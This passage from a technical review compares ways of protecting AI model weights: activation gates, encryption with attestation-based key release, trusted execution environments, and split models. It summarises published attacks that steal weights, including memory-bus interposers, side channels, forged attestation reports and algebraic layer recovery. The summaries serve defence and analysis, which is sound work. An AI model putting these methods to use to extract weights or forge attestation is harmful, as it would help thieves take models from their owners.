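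Pei and colleagues point out that one extra millisecond hardly matters for video, which allows about 33 milliseconds per frame. In a separate test on a face classifier, *LymphNode* added 7.3% to the time per query. They call the overhead "negligible", which fits that test and the video example but would be misleading for a system that handles single images as fast as possible. An authorised user also has to hide a credential in every image, which takes up to about two more milliseconds at the speed Pei and colleagues report.

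Khan's gate for language models causes a larger slowdown. Llama 3.2 slowed by about 41%, from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second, and Qwen2.5 by about 40%, from 26.5 to 16.0. Khan attributes this to Python code that runs separately from the model's optimised routines, and expects that combining the operations would reduce the slowdown.

The operation counts support this explanation. Transforming the roughly 3,000 values in Llama's hidden state takes about 40,000 operations per token, compared with about six billion for the rest of the model. Yet the gate added about 30 milliseconds per token, and a version with a fixed transform was just as slow. Khan has not published timings for a faster implementation.

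KeyObf's key also adds little delay, but the disguises around it add much more. Song and colleagues measured an average inference time of 208.65 milliseconds for six unprotected networks and 391.31 milliseconds for the protected versions, on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor and an RTX 6000 Ada GPU. Without key binding, the disguised networks still took 390.01 milliseconds. The increase over the unprotected networks ranged from 21% for MobileNetV2 to 125% for ResNet44. An owner could avoid most of this delay by using only the key, but would lose the disguises that help hide the missing factors.

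*LLA* reports that protecting 2,048 neurons with a 7,168-bit key, or 3.5 bits per neuron, adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. The main extra step multiplies a list of 2,048 values by a square matrix. If the chip used ordinary matrix multiplication, protecting four times as many neurons would take about 16 times as much extra arithmetic, which would still add less than 2%. *LLA* counts operations and does not measure time, and *LymphNode* shows how much the two can differ. *LLA* also needs an accelerator with additional circuits to shuffle the values, so an owner cannot use it on GPUs that customers already have.

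### Retraining and lost accuracy

Ordinary encryption requires no training. *LLA*, KeyObf and the sparse lock by Xue and colleagues also work on models that are already trained, although Pei and colleagues list the sparse lock among methods that need retraining.

Other gates require substantial training. *AuthNet* (2024) builds an authentication check into a trained network and then fine-tunes the later layers for 50 passes through the data, the same number used to train the original network. Across six image networks, accuracy for authorised users fell by 1.18% on average, and the added inference time was negligible. Unauthorised users still got 22% of answers right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Yan's gates run the network with both right and wrong keys during training, which should roughly double the computation in each step.

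In EdgePro, raising the setting for the number of locked neurons from 10 to 50 made each pass of ResNet-18's training take several times as long and lowered its accuracy. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* also reports that badly chosen scale factors could make a network impossible to train. With suitable settings, authorised accuracy fell by only 0 to 2.8 percentage points on six networks that classify scientific papers.

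Khan fine-tuned a small adapter, which takes less compute than retraining a whole model. With the right key, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 25.92 to 31.13 for Llama and from 24.50 to 29.80 for Qwen. Khan attributes the rise to instruction fine-tuning, not to the gate. Comparing these models with versions fine-tuned on the same examples without the gate would test this.

Each attempt to create a soft lock, which has no key, took about one hour of GPU time. Soft locks do not slow inference for authorised users, but they can reduce accuracy. The measured loss was up to 10 percentage points for locks based on pruning and up to 41 for locks based on the number format. Unauthorised users who imitate the approved number format or sparsity in software get the right answers at about half the speed. In one test with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, throughput fell from 4,692 to 2,468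 tokens per second. That slowdown might deter a company serving many customers, but it is unlikely to deter someone running the model at home.

### The costs side by side

Homomorphic encryption is slow, and *LLA*'s gate may add almost no overhead. But encryption is not slow when software decrypts a file only once, and confidential computing on well-configured servers slows a model less than Khan's gate or *LymphNode* does on single images. Speed is therefore a weak reason for an owner to gate a file rather than encrypt it.

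The table gives each result against its own baseline. Most of the speed figures cannot be compared directly because they variously measure start-up delay, delay on every answer, or the number of operations, and Zuo and colleagues simulated their chip. The networks also range from small image classifiers to a language model with 397 billion parameters. Perplexity and accuracy are different measures too.

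| Method | Effect on speed | Retraining or data | Hardware | Loss for authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES once, 16 GB file (calculated) | about 2 s at start-up | none | one AES engine | none |
| AES once, ResNet18, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* | 0.3 s at start-up | none | ordinary processor | none |
| *Deep-Lock* | slower on every query, no figure stated | none | secure key storage | none |
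| Full memory encryption, Zuo and colleagues | 45–54% fewer instructions per cycle | none | AES engines in the chip | none |
| SEAL, Zuo and colleagues | 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle | ranking of weights | modified chip | none |
| *GuardNN*, Hua and colleagues | 0.2–3.1% slower | none | modified accelerator | none |
| Confidential computing, NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens per second | none | recent server GPU and processor | none |
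| Confidential computing, Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% slower if tuned, 30–40% if not | none | recent server GPU and processor | none |
| Homomorphic encryption, Cerium | 134 s per run of Llama-3-8B | varies | several GPUs | depends on approximations |
| KeyObf, Song and colleagues | 88% longer on average | none | none special | 0.01 points |
| *LLA* | under 0.1% more arithmetic, time not measured | no retraining | modified accelerator | none |
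| *LymphNode*, Pei and colleagues | 61–69% longer for one image, 7–15% fewer images per second in batches | 50–100 images | protected device software | none by design |
| Khan's gate | about 40% fewer tokens per second | fine-tuning of an adapter | none special | perplexity 20–22% higher |
| *AuthNet* | negligible | 50 passes of fine-tuning | none special | 1.18% on average |

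## Encrypted weights in systems now in use

A model's owner can now send encrypted weights to a server that someone else runs, and release the key only after the server supplies a signed hardware report. The necessary processors and GPUs are on sale, and in NVIDIA's tests the protection reduced a large language model's throughput by less than 8%. Phones have had weaker protection, and many apps have shipped models that anyone could copy. Since 2025, researchers have also defeated the server hardware's protection several times, using access that a customer who owns the server would normally have.

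### How the key reaches the model

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for running one company's model on another company's servers. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that covers a whole simulated computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory to keep the server's operating system, administrators and hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) from reading it.

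In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that sets out when such a machine may have the key. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the service that releases the key both sign it. One condition is a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a fingerprint of the software on a machine, and it changes if anyone alters that software.

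The key then reaches the model in six steps:

1. The customer's server receives the encrypted weights and starts the serving software in a protected virtual machine.
2. The serving software asks the custodian's key broker for the key. The broker replies with a challenge that works only once.
3. The serving software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that covers the challenge, the measurement and the public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
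4. The broker traces the signatures back to the chip makers, checks for revoked certificates and looks for the measurement on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the matching private key, which stays in the protected machine, can open the result.
6. The serving software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

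The challenge prevents a customer from reusing an old report. The temporary keys protect against an impostor who passes on a report from somebody else's approved machine. The impostor would receive a sealed key but could not open it, as Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at the factory to sign the GPU's reports, and never exposes the key to software. An NVIDIA service compares these reports and the processor's measurements with known good values.

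The manifest also lets an owner withdraw access, which is impossible once a customer has a readable file. The serving software must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop answering requests and erase the key. Siddique cautions that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the key has left memory.

Attestation identifies the approved software but does not make it safe. If the approved program includes a function that exports weights, the customer can use it, and the hardware report will still be correct. The builder therefore has to review the serving software as carefully as they review the key broker.

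### What the 91 public checks test

OPAQUE supplies 91 public test cases with the standard. They cover signatures on the manifest, the rules for releasing a key, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The reference software passes all of them.

None of these cases uses a report from a real chip. The test software generates the hardware evidence and signs it with synthetic certificates. The suite also leaves out cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A separate public example runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a key. When Siddique ran a similar example, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one.

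A pass therefore shows that the broker's code makes the right decision when the evidence is genuine. It doesn't show whether a real processor keeps weights secret. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real hardware, but a successful exchange between honest parties is little evidence of how well the hardware resists an attacker.

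### Where the weights are readable

A GPU cannot protect a model by itself. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found that the H100's confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine holds the model before the GPU receives it and has full control over the GPU's settings, so an attacker who breaks into it has in effect broken into the GPU too.

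Weights travel encrypted from the processor to the GPU because an attacker could tap the connection. According to Gu and colleagues, they must be unencrypted in the H100's memory while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid, who tested the newer Blackwell GPUs, write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too. The two accounts may both be right, since they concern different generations of hardware. In either case, the circuits that multiply the weights can only use them once they are decrypted.

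The H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, and someone who opened the package to read the memory would probably ruin the chip. This makes the GPU's memory harder to tap than the main processor's, which comes on separate modules that a technician can unplug. The threat model for these GPUs excludes attacks that involve opening the package.

Outsiders have trouble checking the rest of the design. NVIDIA publishes overviews but leaves many technical details undocumented, so Gu and colleagues worked out how the system operates from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. Fewer people can look for faults in an unpublished design, although Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a company to publish it.

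In an experiment in *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker ran a program on the same GPU as a language model, gained the ability to read any of the GPU's memory, and copied out weights. The attack used Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Simple statistics on the copied weights were enough to identify the public model from which the victim's model had been fine-tuned. The experiment did not rebuild a working model. It also required the attacker and the victim to share a GPU, whereas a typical confidential deployment assigns the whole GPU to one protected machine.

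### Models inside phone apps

The best-known survey of phone apps, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), found much weaker protection. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues analysed 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets and identified 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the weights. Using techniques they called unsophisticated, they also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did use encryption or another protection. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

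The survey is five years old, so its percentages may not describe today's apps, but the weakness behind the 66% remains. An app that decrypts its model into ordinary memory leaves readable weights there while it runs, and the phone's owner can take control of the phone and look for them.

Apple has offered encryption for models in iPhone apps since 2020. The phone fetches the key from Apple's servers when an app first loads the model, and the operating system decrypts the weights only in memory. This stops someone from getting the weights just by unpacking the app, as Sun and colleagues did with the unprotected models. It protects less against someone who has taken over the operating system.

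Many phones also contain a trusted execution environment, usually Arm's TrustZone, which manufacturers use for tasks such as protecting films from copying. It generally has little memory and cannot use the phone's graphics chip, so running a whole model there can be slow or impossible.

### Keeping only part of a model inside

When a trusted execution environment lacks the memory or speed to run a whole model, designers often put only some of the layers in it. Memory was once a tight limit on Intel computers as well. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that an earlier version of SGX, Intel's protection for single programs, supported 512 MB of encrypted memory, while an eight-billion-weight model needs about 16 GB.

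Splitting a model exposes more than the layers left outside. In the two-neuron network, suppose the owner hides the output layer and leaves the hidden layer readable. The machine owner can calculate h1 and h2 for any input and see the final score:

| Input | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three queries reveal the whole protected output layer, which computes a × h1 + b × h2 + c, where a, b and c are unknown. Between the top two rows, only h2 changes, rising by 4 while the score falls by 4, so b is −1. The rows for (2, 1) and (3, 1) then give a + c = 3 and 2a + c = 6, so a is 3 and c is 0.

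Recovering the weights of a larger output layer takes more queries, but the same algebra works if the attacker can see the layer's inputs and raw scores. The calculation is harder if the system returns only the class. It is also harder if several layers in a row are hidden, because the attacker cannot see the values that pass between them.

The problem is worse if the owner fine-tuned a public model, because an attacker can fill in the hidden layers with their public counterparts and retrain. In 2024 Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested existing ways of splitting a model and found them vulnerable to such attacks. The best balance between security and speed also varied with the model and the data, so an owner could not rely on a fixed rule about which layers to hide.

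Zhang and colleagues proposed choosing the split before training. Their design keeps an unchanged public model outside and puts everything the network learned from the owner's private data into small added pieces, which stay inside. An attacker who reads the outside part learns only what was already public. In their tests, this protected the private part as well as shielding the entire model would, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs.

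Values still have to cross the boundary for every answer, and the design must disguise them. That step has risks, as Saini and colleagues' attack on locks like TransLinkGuard showed.

### Learning weights from memory accesses

The weights of a model that runs entirely in protected memory can still leak through the way its software uses that memory. The operating system cannot read an SGX enclave, the protected area that holds a program, but it manages the enclave's memory and can observe which parts the program accesses.

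Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used this to recover weights. Many activation functions calculate an exponential, and the usual code for exponentials follows different paths for very large, very small and ordinary numbers. An attacker who can tell which path the code took learns what range a neuron's sum fell in. By varying the inputs, the attacker can find where the path changes and work back to the weights. Li and colleagues' attack on HPNN also relied on finding a neuron's switching point, but Spielman and colleagues did not need to see the network's output.

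Their test network had 11 inputs and ran in TensorFlow Microlite, a version of Google's machine-learning software for small devices. They recovered every weight and bias in its first layer with an average error below 1%, using 20 queries per input per weight. With 55 runs, accuracy improved to more than five decimal places. In deeper layers, they recovered only some of the parameters, and only under certain conditions.

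The attacker needed full administrative control of the computer and knowledge of the program's code, but not physical access. Cloud operators and customers who run the model on site have that control. The network was small, which limits what the result shows about large models. Even at 20 queries per weight, a layer with ten million weights would take 200 million queries.

Programmers can prevent this leak by writing code that follows the same path whatever the numbers are, as cryptographic programmers already try to do. Intel leaves this to the programmers who use its hardware. Spielman and colleagues found activation functions with input-dependent memory accesses throughout popular machine-learning software.

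In a related finding about TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from cache behaviour and timing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that developers can prevent such attacks by following Intel's advice on writing software.

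### Tapping and altering memory traffic

Chip makers gave up some protection when they extended trusted execution environments from small programs to whole servers. The older SGX for personal computers varied its encryption on every write. Current server processors do not, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bytes until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major common cause of two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The processors use AES, but the theorem about AES-256-GCM does not cover their memory encryption, because an observer can tell when a value repeats.

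TEE.fail exploits those repetitions. Chuang and colleagues placed an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, in servers with current DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They built the interposer setup for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. The attack also required control of the server's software.

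The researchers extracted a key used to certify attestation reports from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign any report they liked. They then used GPU evidence from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation while running GPU jobs with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

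In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by interfering with the traffic. Its interposer, built from parts costing $159, makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check that it is current. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first active attack of its kind to work on DDR5.

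The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to install the board. After that, the attack runs from software alone. On Intel TDX in its default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving no sign in the virtual machine's attestation status. If the virtual machine were running a model, the copied memory would include the weights.

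TDX also has a stricter mode that blocks this way of reading another machine's memory. But in either mode, the attackers could start their own virtual machine and replace its measurement with that of a trusted one. The effects on AMD processors were more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both manufacturers again replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models.

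### Attacks through software alone

Two attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, did not require physical access to the server. Manufacturers count such attacks as failures because the hardware is supposed to withstand a malicious host.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD processors called Fabricked (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The processors rely on a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. A host with malicious start-up firmware could stop the processor from setting up this table, although the processor still reported success. The host could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time on the Zen 5 generation. AMD listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

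An update helps a model's owner only if the key broker can recognise machines that lack it. AMD designed its signing keys for this purpose. Each processor contains a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly to produce a different key for each firmware version. Someone with the key for one firmware version can calculate the keys for older versions but not newer ones, so a machine with old firmware should be unable to sign as an updated one.

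Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke this arrangement on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who controlled the host and could replace its firmware could extract the seed itself, then forge reports for any firmware version. Requiring the latest version therefore does not protect a broker against a Milan processor attacked in this way. The broker could refuse all Milan processors, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation.

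### What a forged report unlocks

If the broker does not check which machine is requesting the key, a thief can forge a report using any one compromised machine of an accepted type, without attacking the server that normally runs the model. The thief copies the encrypted file, presents a forged report containing their own public key, and receives the model's key without having to break AES. Help Net Security notes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, because a valid signature does not show whether the key used was authorised or extracted by an attacker.

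An owner can reduce this risk by accepting only machines on an approved list. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation issues a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it manages. The broker checks the number in the attestation report against the certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. A signing key stolen from another processor does not help the thief, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips.

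Such a list works well if the owner trusts whoever guards the machines, as with a large cloud company. It gives much less protection in the case OPAQUE designed its standard for, where the customer is the one the owner wants to keep out but also runs the server in their own building. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach an organisation's machines, and Intel's and AMD's also exclude physical attacks. The owner then has to rely on contracts and inspections, or have a third party house the server.

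A client may also check the right machine and then send its secrets to the wrong one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that secures web connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a client's data to a malicious machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The Weight Custody Manifest encrypts the model's key directly for the attested machine, which should defeat a simple diversion but would not protect the key if the attacker had extracted that machine's secrets.

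### Activation gates in products

No well-known commercial product uses an activation gate to lock its model, though a company could use one without announcing it. The published schemes are research prototypes. Some, including HPNN and *LLA*, need chips with extra circuits for the gate, while an owner who chooses encryption can rent a suitable server today.

### Guidance on securing weights

Published guidance recommends encryption alongside many other controls. RAND advises that organisations deploying models encrypt the weights and restrict access by role. In 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies recommended isolating stored weights, for example in a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module, which is a device that protects keys and other secrets.

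A 2024 study by RAND and Irregular defined five security levels for model weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the third level, adapted from a US government catalogue. The controls address 31 of the more feasible lines of attack by organised criminals and insiders, and RAND expects that an organisation could introduce them within six to twelve months.

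*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first version of a standard for the highest security level, which is meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable states. A narrower whitepaper, hosted by Anthropic, sets out principles for confidential computing services that protect users' data, the model's weights and architecture, or both.
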